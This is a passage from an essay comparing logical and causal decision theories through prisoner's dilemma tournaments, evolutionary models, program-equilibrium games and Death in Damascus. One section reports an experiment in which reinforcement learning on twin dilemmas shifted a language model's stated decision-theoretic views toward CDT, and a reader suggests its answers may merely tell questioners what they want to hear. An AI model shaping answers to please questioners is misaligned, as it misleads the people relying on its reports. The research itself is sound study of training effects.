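The LDT agents can't improve their scores by choosing at random. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that two agents with the same decision procedure can act differently if the procedure has each of them flip a coin. If each LDT agent cooperates with probability *c*, independently in each game, she averages 1 + *c* against another LDT agent and 1 − *c* against the CDT agent. Her total is 98(1 + *c*) + (1 − *c*), or 99 + 97*c*, which is highest when she always cooperates.

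In the tournament, an LDT agent cares only about her own score, and she cooperates because she expects to score 196 instead of 99. The LDT agents' losing out is therefore not explained by their caring about one another. A reader of Dai's 2023 post suggested roughly that explanation, saying that members of the larger group are handicapped by caring about more people. Dai replied that timeless agents would exploit each other whenever they could do it without bad consequences for themselves.

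The CDT agent's success depends on anonymity. If the LDT agents could recognize her, they would defect against her and cooperate with each other. She would then get 99, and they would get 197 each (98 × 2 + 1). Topper likewise finds that an FDT agent stops cooperating with an opponent once it knows that the opponent does not share its decision function.

The LDT agents know that one of their 99 opponents is a CDT agent, and they assign the right probability to meeting her in any particular game. She would defect in any case, so she doesn't have to disguise herself or even know that she is the only CDT agent. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that she wins by concealing what she is, which would be useful to an agent with any decision theory.

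### Putting both agents in the same position

The scores of 297 and 196 are not quite comparable, because the CDT agent plays against 99 LDT agents, while each LDT agent plays against 98 LDT agents and one defector. An LDT agent would have scored 198 against 99 cooperators. So of the 101-point difference, 99 points come from the CDT agent's choice to defect and 2 come from having better opponents.

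Arbital removes this difference by testing each agent separately in a game called "me and 98 LDT agents". The 98 LDT agents cooperate in both tests. When the tested agent is a CDT agent, each of the 98 gets 97 × 2 = 194 by cooperating, compared with 98 if they all defect. The CDT agent defects against all of them and gets 98 × 3 = 294, while an LDT agent in the same position cooperates and gets 98 × 2 = 196.

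A participant in the 2009 discussion had proposed a similar comparison. In each of two parallel universes, a child is born into a large population of timeless agents. One child, Alice, is a timeless agent too, but the other, Bob, has a mutation that makes him follow CDT. Both look like everyone else, so their neighbors can't tell which decision theory they follow. Each plays many prisoner's dilemmas with these neighbors, and Bob does better.

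Jaime Sevilla, commenting on Arbital, couldn't see how LDT was losing the tournament. He reckoned that an LDT agent gets about 200 points by cooperating, while a CDT agent who took the same approach as the players around her would get about 100. His figures are slightly too high because he leaves out the lone defector. Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent would not think it fair to compare her result among 99 CDT agents with an LDT agent's result among 99 LDT agents, because the two would face different opponents. Sevilla agreed, and thought a fair test should describe a tournament with one blank space and then put each agent in that space.

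The game with 98 LDT agents is a test of this kind. It also meets a reader's objection to the $9 rock in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*. The reader argued that a rational agent shouldn't have to do at least as well as her opponent, only as well as anyone else could in her place. The CDT agent in the original tournament merely does better than her opponents, whereas in the cleaner version she does better than an LDT agent would in her place.

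### A logical agent outside the lockstep

One reply on Arbital is that CDT agents aren't the only ones that can do this. Suppose the newcomer is LDT-Prime, which runs a slightly different version of the LDT algorithm from the other agents and no longer regards its choice as tied to theirs. LDT-Prime reasons that the other 98 will cooperate whatever its own procedure recommends, so it defects and gets 294, the same as the CDT agent. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where it ends up richer than the CDT agent.

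A program that always defects would also get 294. The tournament rewards any agent that defects when its choice isn't correlated with the others' choices, and following CDT is only one way to do so. This is a good answer to the claim that the result shows CDT's rule to be superior, but it is a weaker defense of the LDT agents, who still get 196. A causal decision theorist can say that LDT-Prime did well because, in this game, it chose as she would have.

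It is also unclear how different LDT-Prime has to be. Real agents will rarely have identical programs. If a small change to the code is enough to make LDT-Prime defect, then LDT agents written by different programmers should defect against one another, and LDT would explain cooperation only between near-exact copies. Dai made this point to a reader who had suggested that an agent with slightly different code might defect. He said supporters hope that enough correlation survives even large differences in code. If it does, LDT-Prime may be wrong to think it can defect without the others doing the same.

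An LDT agent can't safely defect just because she differs from the others in some way. Suppose each agent has a different serial number and reasons that, since nobody else has her number, her choice isn't tied to theirs. They would all defect, and in a game with 99 of them, each would get 98. LDT-Prime can benefit from defecting only if the other agents can't use its reason for defecting. Being the only agent of its kind might be such a reason, because the other 98 know that they have copies.

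Another example, from the discussion of Dai's 2023 post, has most of the agents in blue rooms and a few in red rooms. Suppose there are 100 agents, all with the same procedure, and only one is in a red room. If the rule is to cooperate in a blue room and defect in a red one, the agent in the red room gets 297 and the others get 196. An agent who knew from the start that she would be in the red room would like this rule. An agent who had to choose the rule before learning her color would have a 1 percent chance of being in the red room, so she would compare:

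- Defecting only in a red room: 0.01 × 297 + 0.99 × 196 = 197.01
- Cooperating in either room: 198

She would prefer to cooperate in either room. Under updateless decision theory, she should follow that rule even after she finds herself in the red room. On this version of LDT, then, LDT-Prime's algorithm must have been different from the start, and she can't be an ordinary LDT agent who has just discovered that she is unusual.

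An LDT agent in the tournament can't decide to become LDT-Prime either. If her procedure recommended the change, the other LDT agents would change too, and they would all act alike again. An outside builder could make an LDT-Prime agent, as long as the builder's decision was not linked to the decisions of the other agents' builders.

### Whether the contest is unfair to LDT agents

Arbital's other reply is that the contest is unfair. It seems to fail LessWrong's choice-only standard, because an LDT agent in the game with 98 others has opponents that mirror her, while a CDT agent or LDT-Prime has opponents that don't. According to LDT's supporters, defecting is therefore worth much less to her:

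| | CDT agent or LDT-Prime | LDT agent, holding the others fixed | LDT agent, varying her procedure's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Defects | 294 | 294 | 98 |

A causal decision theorist uses the middle column and finds that everyone faces the same payoffs, while a supporter of LDT uses the last column and finds that the game pays some defectors 294 and others 98. The same disagreement arose over the $20 bill and the orphanage, where Omega's rule singled out the LDT algorithm.

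No rule in the tournament singles out LDT agents. The 98 opponents cooperate because it is best for them, and all they know about the newcomer is that she is one of the players. Arbital acknowledges that the tournament seems a fairly natural situation, and the kind of problem CDT was made for. It would be strange to dismiss every game in which an agent meets many others who think as she does, even though it is easy to dismiss Omega's bombing as a trick aimed at one theory.

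LDT's supporters also make an excuse much like the two-boxer's in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer says she never had a chance at the million because the box was already empty, and the LDT agent says she never had a chance to defect against 98 cooperators because they would have defected too. A supporter of LDT can accept the second excuse and reject the first, since anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, but not everyone who defects gets 294. The causal decision theorist does the opposite, and each relies on their own theory's counterfactuals.

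Unfairness in the contest would affect only what we can infer about the agents' rationality. Dai originally asked which program you should submit, and unfairness doesn't change the answer. If you cared only about your program's score in this tournament, you would submit a CDT program or another program that defects.

### Defecting to keep CDT agents out

So far the LDT agents have accepted that the game will include a CDT agent. In his first reply to Dai, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the two timeless AIs always defected when you submitted a CDT program. You would get 1 by submitting the CDT program and 5 by submitting a timeless one, so you would submit the timeless one. The AIs would then get 5 each instead of an average of 2.5.

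The risk is that you submit a CDT program anyway, in which case the AIs get only 1. If the threat persuades you with probability *s*, and you would otherwise certainly submit a CDT program, the AIs average 5*s* + (1 − *s*) by making it. This exceeds 2.5 when *s* is above 37.5 percent, so the threat can be worth making even if it fails more often than not.

Such a threat is much less attractive in the tournament. Suppose that 99 LDT agents threaten to defect in every game if the hundredth player follows CDT. If the threat works, the hundredth player is another LDT agent and they get 198 points each. If it fails, they get 99 each. If they make no threat and tolerate a CDT agent, they get 196 each. The threat is therefore worth making only if it works with a probability above 97/99, or about 98 percent. The threshold is this high because a single defector lowers each LDT agent's score by only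 2 points, while punishing her lowers it by another 97.

A threat also needs someone to respond to it. One participant in the 2009 discussion pointed out that a CDT agent might arise by evolution or chance, neither of which responds to incentives. Dai later used a similar case, in which a random mutation turns one member of a group of LDT agents into a CDT agent. Everyone in the group knows that the mutation has happened, but not to whom. Because it has already happened, the LDT agents can't deter it, and defecting would only lower their own scores.

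Dai also changed the original game so that Omega builds the two AIs after you submit your program and tells them nothing about you. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs might still infer that someone had chosen the program. Even then, you could adopt a policy of submitting a CDT program whatever the AIs threaten. Each side would then want to commit first, and the order in which they physically act doesn't determine which side succeeds, because each is reasoning about what the other would do. Yudkowsky described this as an open problem in his theory.

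LDT agents may also have reason to defect if they care about how they rank. In a comment on Arbital, Sevilla imagines a tournament that pays a player 1 for scoring higher than the CDT agent and nothing otherwise. LDT agents who cooperate with probability *c* score 99 + 97*c*, while the CDT agent scores 99 + 198*c*. They can never beat her, but they can tie by always defecting, which they should do if a tie is better than coming second. A reader of Dai's 2023 post gave another reason to defect, that the CDT agents might use their lead to gain further advantages and eventually take over the world.

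These reasons change the game. If an LDT agent prefers 99 points and a tie to 196 points and second place, her points don't measure her utility. She would be right to defect, but that doesn't mean she would lose the original tournament by cooperating.

The same issue arose with *Decision theory paradox*, a 2011 LessWrong post. Omega picks three agents and shows each of them the others' code. Cooperating gives each of the other agents three children, and defecting gives the agent herself two. Each agent cares only about how many children she has. If two timeless agents meet a program that always defects, they cooperate and have three children each, while the program has eight. If they had defected, all three would have had two each.

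A commenter argued that timeless agents who cared about their descendants would defect, so that future generations would contain more timeless agents to cooperate with. Another replied that these agents were maximizing the number of their descendants and should not be criticized for failing to maximize their share of the population. This reply is correct for the game as described, because three children are better than two however many the defector has. But an agent who also cared about her great-grandchildren might reasonably accept fewer children if her descendants would then face fewer defectors.

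### What the tournament refutes

The tournament mainly challenges Arbital's claim that LDT handles a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT, so that nobody loses by switching to LDT. The game with 98 LDT agents is a counterexample. CDT considers it fair, because both agents would get 294 by defecting if the others' choices stayed the same, but the agent who switches to LDT gets 98 fewer points. Arbital concedes that the claim is technically false because of the $20 bill, but this game refutes the claim without any rule aimed at LDT agents.

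A narrower claim may still be true. In another online discussion, Yudkowsky said that CDT would be a good strategy for an agent if nobody else had an algorithm like hers and nobody could learn about hers except by observing her acts. Under these conditions her algorithm matters only through her acts, so LDT recommends the same acts as CDT. LDT handles all of these problems and many more. But causal decision theorists don't think the agent must be unique for a problem to be fair. They think it is fair to ask an LDT agent to play against 98 copies of herself, and the narrower claim doesn't imply that she will do as well as a CDT agent there.

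The counterexample also weakens an argument from self-modification. LDT's supporters point out that a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would want to become more like an LDT agent. In the tournament, a lone CDT agent who could switch to LDT without affecting the others would refuse, because her score would drop from 294 to 196. She would also refuse under an LDT-style calculation, since her decision whether to switch isn't linked to theirs. Dai said in his later comment that she should be careful not to become a timeless agent, let a timeless AI decide for her, or become correlated with timeless agents by accident.

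This doesn't make CDT better in general. An LDT agent would also refuse to switch to CDT, because the other LDT agents would make the same decision and they would all defect. The CDT agent scores highly because her opponents don't follow CDT, and a program that can only defect would do just as well. Dai himself said that the example doesn't necessarily show that LDT is wrong. In his 2023 post, he was unsure whether UDT was on the right track, and thought that work on it had mostly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized.

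Dai also asked how we can know that we are not in the CDT agent's position. People don't have access to their own source code, so someone who joined 98 LDT agents might not know whether her choice was in lockstep with theirs. Suppose she assigns probability *d* to its being in lockstep, and thinks that otherwise they will cooperate whatever she does. She gets 196 by cooperating in either case. By LDT's calculation, defecting is worth 98*d* + 294(1 − *d*), or 294 − 196*d*, so she should cooperate only if *d* is more than one half. A causal decision theorist would tell her to defect whatever *d* is.

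## How the mix of players decides whether defection pays

A CDT agent among 99 LDT agents plays only against cooperators. As the number of CDT agents grows, each meets fewer cooperators, and eventually the LDT agents stop cooperating.

Suppose a large population of LDT and CDT agents plays one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent meets opponents at random and can't tell which kind they are. Let *p* be the share of LDT agents. If they cooperate, the average scores per game are:

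- LDT agent: 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- CDT agent: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

If the LDT agents cooperate, the CDT agents each earn 1 more than they do, whatever *p* is, because both kinds face the same mix of opponents and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any of them. The LDT agents compare the 2*p* they would each get if they all cooperated with the 1 they would each get if they all defected, so they cooperate only if *p* is above one half.

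| Share of LDT agents | LDT agent's score | CDT agent's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | (none present) | 2 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1.99 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 51% | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent's relative success is how her score compares with the other kind of agent's, and her absolute success is the number of points she gets. While the LDT agents cooperate, a CDT agent's relative success stays the same, at one point ahead, but her absolute success falls from almost 3 to about 2 as the share of LDT agents shrinks. It drops to 1 when the LDT agents stop cooperating. Even when only 51 percent of the population are LDT agents, an LDT agent is right by her own theory to cooperate, because she gets 1.02 points instead of 1.

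Relative success matters if the higher-scoring kind of agent becomes more common in each generation. Agents who always cooperated would die out. LDT agents who know *p* would decline only until their share fell to one half. They would then defect, everyone would score 1, and neither kind would have an advantage. The population's average score would have fallen from nearly 2 to 1, even though selection favored the higher-scoring kind at every step.

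### Meeting one's own kind

These results depend on random matching. Suppose instead that an agent meets her own kind for certain with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If the LDT agents cooperate, the scores become:

- LDT agent: 2*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2*p*
- CDT agent: *r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*p*) = 1 + (1 − *r*) × 2*p*

The terms containing *p* are the same in both, so the LDT agent's lead is 2*r* − 1. She is ahead if *r* is more than one half, however rare LDT agents are. With *r* = 1, every LDT agent gets 2 and every CDT agent gets 1, as in the twin dilemma.

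(In a population with equal numbers of each kind, *r* = 0.5 means that an agent meets her own kind 75 percent of the time. This is the same figure as Lewis's threshold for cooperating with these payoffs.)

LDT agents can have reason to cooperate even when *r* is too low for them to outscore CDT agents. They cooperate whenever they have more than a 50 percent chance of meeting one another. With *r* = 0.4 and equal numbers of each kind, that chance is 70 percent. An LDT agent then gets 1.4 by cooperating, compared with 1 if all LDT agents defected, while a CDT agent gets 1.6. The LDT agents would still lose ground to the CDT agents over the generations, even though cooperating raises their own payoff.

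Biologists know the condition on *r* as Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for altruism spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the altruist, and *r* is how closely they are related. Cooperating in this dilemma costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so *r* must exceed one half. Full siblings have a relatedness of exactly one half, which is at the threshold but not above it. Okasha and Martens (2016) note in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. They do here, because cooperating costs 1 and gives 2 whatever the other player does.

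### Evolution and the evidential formula

Brian Skyrms, who developed an early version of CDT, argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is that of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, which gave EDT its standard form. A strategy's fitness is the average number of offspring it brings. To calculate it, we weight each payoff by the probability of meeting the partner type that yields it, conditional on one's own type (Skyrms 2002). EDT weights outcomes in the same way, with the agent's act in place of her type.

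The correlation can arise, for example, because relatives meet often, offspring stay near where they were born, or individuals detect or signal who is likely to cooperate. Skyrms showed that a strictly dominated strategy can spread when there is such correlation. If the correlation is perfect, evolution must select a strictly efficient strategy, meaning one that does better against itself than any other strategy does against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is cooperation.

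Skyrms (2007) explains the difference using the payoff table. With random matching, we compare payoffs vertically (3 against 2 and 1 against 0), and defection does better. With perfect correlation, we compare them diagonally (2 against 1), and cooperation does better.

This doesn't show that EDT is the right theory of rational choice. Selection depends on what each type actually gets on average, which is the quantity one-boxers cite when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich. A causal decision theorist can say that cooperators do well because they have better partners, and that each cooperator would have had one more offspring if she had defected against the same partner. The theorist can accept all of Skyrms's results as a description of which types spread.

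The biology also has a causal reading. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares two mathematically equivalent ways of modeling altruism. "Direct fitness" compares the average number of offspring of altruists with that of everyone else, which here gives the lead of 2*r* − 1. "Inclusive fitness" counts the effects of an altruistic act. The altruist loses 1 and the partner gains 2, and weighting the partner's gain by relatedness again gives 2*r* − 1. The paper argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes clearly, and that its structure resembles CDT's.

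So we can read the same sum as evidential or causal. The causal version counts part of the partner's gain as if it were the altruist's own, which makes sense if we are asking how a gene spreads. But a CDT agent who cares only about her own points has no reason to count her partner's gain, so she will defect however high *r* is.

### Recognizing the other player imperfectly

LDT agents can also cooperate mainly with one another by learning what type of agent they are facing. In Topper's (2020) simulation, FDT agents play alongside CDT agents and agents who always cooperate. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Each FDT agent sees a sometimes incorrect signal of its opponent's type and cooperates when the signal indicates another FDT agent.

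In the first generation, the FDT agents averaged 6.8, the CDT agents 6.1 and the unconditional cooperators 3.1. Equal numbers of each type and signals that are right 90 percent of the time would produce exactly these scores. With perfect signals, the averages would be 7, 6 and 3:

| | Against FDT | Against CDT | Against a cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
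| CDT agent | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

FDT and CDT agents exploit the unconditional cooperators equally. The FDT agents do better only because they cooperate with each other.

FDT's advantage disappears if the signals are too unreliable, and Topper puts the threshold near 65 percent accuracy. A calculation for equal numbers of each type gives about 67 percent. But FDT agents gain from using the signals whenever accuracy is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, for example, they average 6.2, compared with 6 if they always defected. CDT agents average 6.4, because FDT agents often mistake them for other FDT agents and cooperate with them. An FDT agent who cared only about her own score would therefore keep cooperating at an accuracy where CDT agents were taking over the population.

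Topper also considers a population that starts with 90 percent CDT agents and 5 percent of each of the other two types, with signals that are 90 percent accurate. Among 1,000 opponents, 45 are FDT agents whose signals correctly identify them, and about 48 are other agents whose signals wrongly mark them as FDT. So an FDT agent does better to defect even against opponents who appear to be FDT agents, and she then scores the same as a CDT agent. But if random mutation raised the share of FDT agents to a little over 6 percent, they would gain by cooperating and would outscore the CDT agents.

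Topper leaves EDT agents out of the simulation. An EDT agent who thought that other EDT agents would choose as she did could behave just as the FDT agents do. The results therefore favor agents that act on correlations between their choices over CDT agents, but they don't favor FDT in particular.

### Programs that read each other's code

Recognition is much more reliable when the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. LessWrong writers have studied tournaments of this kind in detail. Programmers submit programs, each pair of programs plays a one-shot game, and the programmers collect the winnings.

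A CDT program treats its opponent's output as fixed and always defects. A more sophisticated program cooperates only if its opponent's cooperation depends on its own. To check this, it searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects, and it cooperates if it finds one. Running the opponent's code instead might never finish, because the opponent may be running the program's code too. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability, lets two suitably designed programs find such proofs about each other and both cooperate.

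These programs defect against a program that always defects, and also against one that always cooperates, since in neither case does the opponent's choice depend on theirs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a share *p* of such programs in a population that is otherwise CDT programs, the scores are:

- Conditional cooperator: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*
- CDT program: 1

The conditional cooperators now have both the higher score and the lead in every mix, because a CDT program no longer meets any player it can exploit. A programmer who follows CDT could still submit a conditional cooperator, since her choice of program causally affects the other programs, as in Wei Dai's game. So CDT can give the programmer good advice even though the comparison shows that it is a poor rule for the program to follow.

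Writing the better program is difficult. Suppose a program gets $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*, and it decides by trying to prove what it would get for each. If it first proves that it will output *a*, then "if I output *b*, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense, because any conditional with a false "if" clause is true. The program compares $1 with nothing and outputs *a*, just as it proved it would. No step in its reasoning is false, yet it makes the worse choice. Someone who knew how the program searched for proofs might be able to exploit this. Programs that cooperate conditionally need a way to avoid these misleading proofs. This is a concrete form of LDT's problem of how to suppose that one's algorithm had a different output.

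They can also face hard bargains. A program might cooperate with 99 percent probability if its opponent is certain to cooperate, and defect otherwise. An opponent that accepts these terms averages 1.98 and the demanding program averages 2.01, while refusing leaves both with 1. Accepting is much better in this one game, but if everyone accepted, programmers would have a reason to submit programs that demanded more. A program therefore has to weigh its score in the game against how its policy affects which opponents it will meet, as a responder does in the ultimatum game.

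### A paradox with three players

With three players, timeless agents can lose ground to a defector even though they can read its code. The 2011 puzzle "PD with three" uses the game described earlier, in which cooperating gives each of the other two agents three children and defecting gives the agent herself two. The possible groups of timeless agents and defectors do as follows:

| Group | Children of each timeless agent | Children of each defector |
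|---|---|---|
| Three timeless agents | 6 | (none present) |
| Two timeless agents, one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One timeless agent, two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | (none present) | 2 |

If groups form at random in a large population with a share *p* of timeless agents, the average numbers of children are:

- Timeless agent: 6*p*² + 3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*²
- Defector: 8*p*² + 2(1 − *p*²) = 2 + 6*p*²

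The timeless agents' lead is 2*p*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is their share of the population. They do better than the defectors while they are in the minority and worse once they are in the majority, so the population settles at an even split. Everyone then has 3.5 children on average, compared with six in a population of only timeless agents.

A cruder "clique" program, which cooperates only if both other players are exact copies of it, does better. In a population of clique programs and defectors, a clique program has six children when it meets two copies of itself and two children otherwise, so it outscores defectors in any mix and eventually replaces them. It also outscores timeless agents in any mix. With equal numbers of each, for example, clique programs average 4.5 children and timeless agents average 3.5.

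Paradoxically, a clique program does this by sometimes having fewer children than it could. When it meets one copy of itself and one defector, the program and its copy both defect and have two children each. Two timeless agents in the same position would cooperate and have three each, but they would help the defector more than themselves.

But the clique program's success is fragile, because it treats any program with different code as an outsider. Two groups of clique programs written by different people would defect against each other, even if their code differed only in a trivial detail. LDT's supporters hope that timeless agents could cooperate despite such differences.

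### Training a language model in twin dilemmas

The arithmetic of mixed populations also applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its answers more or less likely depending on their scores. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers gave it 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market vendors choose whether to hold or cut their prices. The prompts never used terms such as "cooperate" or "decision theory", but the model reliably recognized the situation.

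Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. These are the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each. (Some prompts raised the lone defector's payoff to 10.)

At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by its average score against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose the model cooperates 90 percent of the time. In a very large group, a cooperating answer gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and a defecting one gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, so training makes defection more likely. As in the mixed population, defectors score 1 point more than cooperators, whatever the share of cooperators.

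In a small group, the lead is slightly bigger, because an answer doesn't play against itself and a defector therefore faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does. The researchers prove that a defecting answer never scores below the average. With these payoffs, their formula gives a defector a total lead of *n* + 1 points in a group of *n*. For a group of 100, the lead is 101 points, which matches the gap between 297 and 196 in the tournament with one CDT agent.

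Identical copies count as randomly matched because, at any given step, the model has a fixed probability of cooperating on each prompt. Given that probability, one answer is no evidence about another, so the grading works as if *r* were zero. The researchers point out that even an EDT agent would defect if she knew exactly how likely she was to cooperate, since her choice would be no evidence about her copy's. If she thought every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, cooperating would raise her credence that her copy cooperates to two thirds, and defecting would lower it to one third. Cooperating would score 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so she would still defect. She would cooperate if she were sure that the probability was either 0 or 100 percent but didn't know which.

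Training converged after 70 steps. In its sample answer to the vendor prompt at the first step, the model reasoned that an identical copy would match its choice, and it held its price. In the sample from the last step, it argued that slashing the price was better whatever the other vendor did.

The model's stated views changed too. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times for its favorite decision theory, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also gave it 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes from an existing benchmark. On 24, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on two it changed the other way. Only three of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and three were abstract questions.

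It is unsurprising that the model learned to defect, because Bell and colleagues had proved in 2021 that a broad class of learning agents can settle only on behavior characteristic of CDT when rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its acts. The new finding is that training on choices also changed the model's answers to philosophical questions. This change is not evidence that CDT is correct, because the grading held the other answers fixed when it compared cooperating with defecting.

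The researchers stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple setting and designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on problems that so closely resemble the twin dilemma, and that the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more realistic multi-agent training. Other training might easily override it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. One reader also doubted that a model's answers reveal a settled preference, since they may reflect what the model predicts the questioner wants to hear.

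Another reader argued that the training method must be badly broken because the model's average reward had fallen during training. One of the researchers replied that the final model would still outscore the original one against the same opponent. Both points are correct. With the basic payoffs, a model that cooperates with probability *c* averages *c* against itself, so it earns nothing once it learns always to defect. But against any fixed opponent, defecting more often raises its score.

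A different grading rule could reverse the result. If each answer's reward were the pair's total under the basic payoffs, training would favor cooperation, because a pair would earn 2 when both cooperated, 1 when one did and 0 when neither did. A third reader suggested starting with many separate populations and letting those with the highest average scores spread. Defectors would still become more common within each mixed population, but populations with more cooperators would grow faster. The outcome would depend on how strong each kind of selection was and how much the populations mixed with one another.

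## Cases where causal decision theory seems to lose by its own standard

A CDT agent does better than the LDT agents around her in some populations, but she ends up poor in Newcomb's problem. According to the opportunity defence, this is because she rarely had a million dollars available to take. To check whether the defence covers a loss, we can hold fixed everything outside the agent's control and ask what she would have got by doing what her richer rivals do. If she would have got more, the defence doesn't cover the loss, and she has lost by the standard that CDT itself uses to compare acts.

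### Newcomb University

An agent can seem to hurt herself for no reason and still have this defence. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a one-act play, imagines a causal decision theorist named Professor Causey who puts his finger into every electrical outlet he passes and gets a shock each time. The outlets scan the brains of people who approach, predict whether they will touch, and run one of two programs:

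| | Program for people who will touch | Program for people who will not |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the outlet | Shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leaves it alone | Stronger shock | Nothing |

Causey touches the outlets because touching them gives a better result under either program. The predictions are so accurate that nobody has yet heard the melody or felt the stronger shock. Freshmen who haven't taken his course don't touch the outlets and are unharmed.

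Causey's case is Newcomb's problem with shocks in place of money, even though his behaviour looks ridiculous. When he reaches an outlet, it is already running the first program, and leaving it alone would give him the stronger shock, so the opportunity defence applies to him. A causal decision theorist can add that Causey may be foolish to work in such a building, or to remain the sort of person who touches outlets, even if he did not choose badly at the outlet.

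In the next scene, an evidential decision theorist named Professor Evidentia wants a visitor, Ms. Neutra, to suffer as few shocks as possible. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire a stun gun at Neutra, and gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not. Firing would give Neutra one shock, but it is evidence that she did not receive the 20 last week, so Evidentia prepares to fire. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia blocks her own ears. If Evidentia knew, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have foreseen that and given Neutra the 20 shocks.

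Neutra calls both professors irrational. They answer that their problems have the same structure and that almost no decision theorist thinks both of them are wrong. Elga agrees with the professors. He suspects that our intuitions mislead us in at least one scene, perhaps because we picture an ordinary outlet or an ordinary smoke detector. If he is right, a critic of CDT needs to show a loss that the opportunity defence does not cover, because describing behavior that looks absurd isn't enough.

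### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described an early candidate in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death works from an appointment book whose entries are based on reliable predictions made weeks before, and the man will die only if he is in the city listed in the book.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a numerical version in which the agent values survival at $1,000, going to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. If her credence that Death will be in Damascus is *d*, staying scores 1,000(1 − *d*) and leaving scores 1,000*d* − 1. If she is 90 percent sure that she will stay, she is also 90 percent sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then scores $100 and leaving $899, so she starts to favor leaving. But the more likely she is to leave, the more she expects Death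 in Aleppo, and the higher staying scores.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce look for a point where this back-and-forth stops, using Skyrms's model of deliberation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's current credences determine how she should score her acts, but not yet what she should do. Before acting, she should take account of everything she can freely learn about what her acts would cause, and this includes her own leanings. She proceeds as follows:

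1. She scores her acts using her current credences.
2. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform the act that looks better.
3. She revises her credence about where Death will be.
4. She repeats these steps until neither act looks better than the other.

In this version the scores are equal when 1,000(1 − *d*) = 1,000*d* − 1, so *d* is 0.5005. She is then 50.05 percent confident that she will stay, and each act scores $499.50. Joyce thinks she may now do either. Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, not which act is rational. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes her final choice as breaking a tie.

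Deliberating in this way answers some other objections to CDT quite well. In an example by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that probably only a psychopath would press it. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) assigns Paul a utility of −1,000 for dying and 100 for living in a world without psychopaths. Paul starts out 95 percent sure that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 45 and not pressing has 0. If he acted at once, he would press. But leaning toward pressing makes him think it more likely that he is a psychopath, and he ends his deliberation with only about a 5 percent credence that he will press.

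Death, however, meets the agent wherever she goes. Levinstein and Soares object that she will sometimes pay $1 to go to Aleppo even though she is certain to die there. The opportunity defence doesn't apply to the lost dollar, since Death was in Aleppo and she would have lived by staying in Damascus. But someone who always stays in Damascus also misses a chance to live, and ends up only $1 better off than she does.

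### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed made the problem harder in 2014 by adding a third option. In Levinstein and Soares's version, travel is free and a merchant offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, the toss decides where she goes. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her an even chance of survival. If she doesn't buy it, she is sure to die.

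CDT recommends against buying. Going to Aleppo scores $1,000*d* and staying scores $1,000(1 − *d*), so at least one of them scores $500 or more. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so it scores the average of the two minus the fee, which is $499 whatever *d* is. An average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers, so CDT would recommend against paying even a cent. Deliberation doesn't change the recommendation, because at its resting point each city scores $500, which is still more than the coin scores.

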